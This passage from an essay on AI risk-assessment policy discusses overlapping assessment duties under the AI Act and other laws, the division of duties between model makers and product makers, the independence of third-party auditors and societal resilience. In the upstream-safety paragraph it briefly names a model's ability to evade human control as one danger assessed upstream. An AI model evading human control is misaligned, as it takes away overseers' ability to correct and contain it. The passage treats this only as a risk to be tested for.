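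Duplicate assessments also waste effort. A company with a large chatbot may owe separate assessments under the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and several American state laws. It may also have to work out which rules apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively assign nearly 40% of 106 AI uses to a risk category under the AI Act. Repeating assessments and working out which rules apply take time that the company could spend testing the product. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting the same test results for several reports, so that each report adds only what its own law requires.

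### Separate duties for model makers and product makers

Dividing assessments between companies can also keep them manageable. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions that such a division could build on. Traditional safety engineers practise "downstream" safety, which means they assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on advanced AI models is mostly "upstream" and concerns dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

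Under this division, the model maker would test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The product maker would assess the product's features, its tools and its likely users. A company that makes both, such as OpenAI, would do both. The division answers the objection that a model developer can't know every product, and it spares hundreds of small companies from repeating the same tests. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of preventing a model from revealing sensitive training data, which is more reliable when done in the model than in each product built on it.

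The product maker would still depend on what the model maker discloses. The AI Act requires model makers to give other companies a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limits. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a few general caveats might satisfy this requirement. The amended Act is stricter when a company turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk purposes.

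Some risks could still be assigned to no one. Many of an agent's tools come from companies that the AI Act treats as neither model providers nor system providers. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. A law that divides the duty should therefore make one company responsible for the combined product. This should usually be the product maker, because it chooses the parts, but only if the model maker has to answer its questions.

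### Who should check the assessment?

Developers have an incentive not to test thoroughly for misuse. A company that builds the best possible hacking tool around its model may discover that it is about to release something dangerous and has no way to fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the company is better off not finding out, and that third parties should lead this kind of testing. Developers have the same incentive when testing product design, because a trial showing that a popular feature makes people lonelier could be expensive to act on and damaging in court.

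An outside assessor's independence depends on its contract. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits which found that the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include shared funding, a list of assessors managed by the regulator, regular rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Assessors may also miss dangers if they can only type questions and read the answers, but giving them deeper access to the model makes it easier for someone to steal it.

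Qualified people are scarce as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has 30 staff and works almost entirely on risks from agents. It pays technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. With so few people, outsiders can't examine every harm in every product. Their time is best spent on severe capabilities and on the features that earn a company the most, because the company has the strongest reasons not to look for harm in those features.

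### The case for societal resilience

However wide its scope, a developer's assessment can't stop everyone with access to a capable model from misusing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such models to remain widely available. They therefore favour many kinds of defence in addition to aligning the models, and call societal resilience the most neglected. Resilience means that hospitals, banks and other institutions can withstand an attack or recover from it, whichever model the attacker used.

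Cyberattacks fit this argument well. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Britain's cybersecurity agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen by November. But institutions may not adapt in time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they are developing the means to guard against the risks.

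Resilience also shifts costs to people who earn nothing from the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in their 2024 essay and argued that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. A duty to assess would at least make developers give others the information they need to defend themselves. For example, a bank can prepare for automated fraud if the developer warns it six months before the release.

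Resilience helps much less with design harms. Schools and doctors can learn to recognise dependence on a chatbot, but they can't change how the chatbot responds when a lonely user tries to end a conversation.
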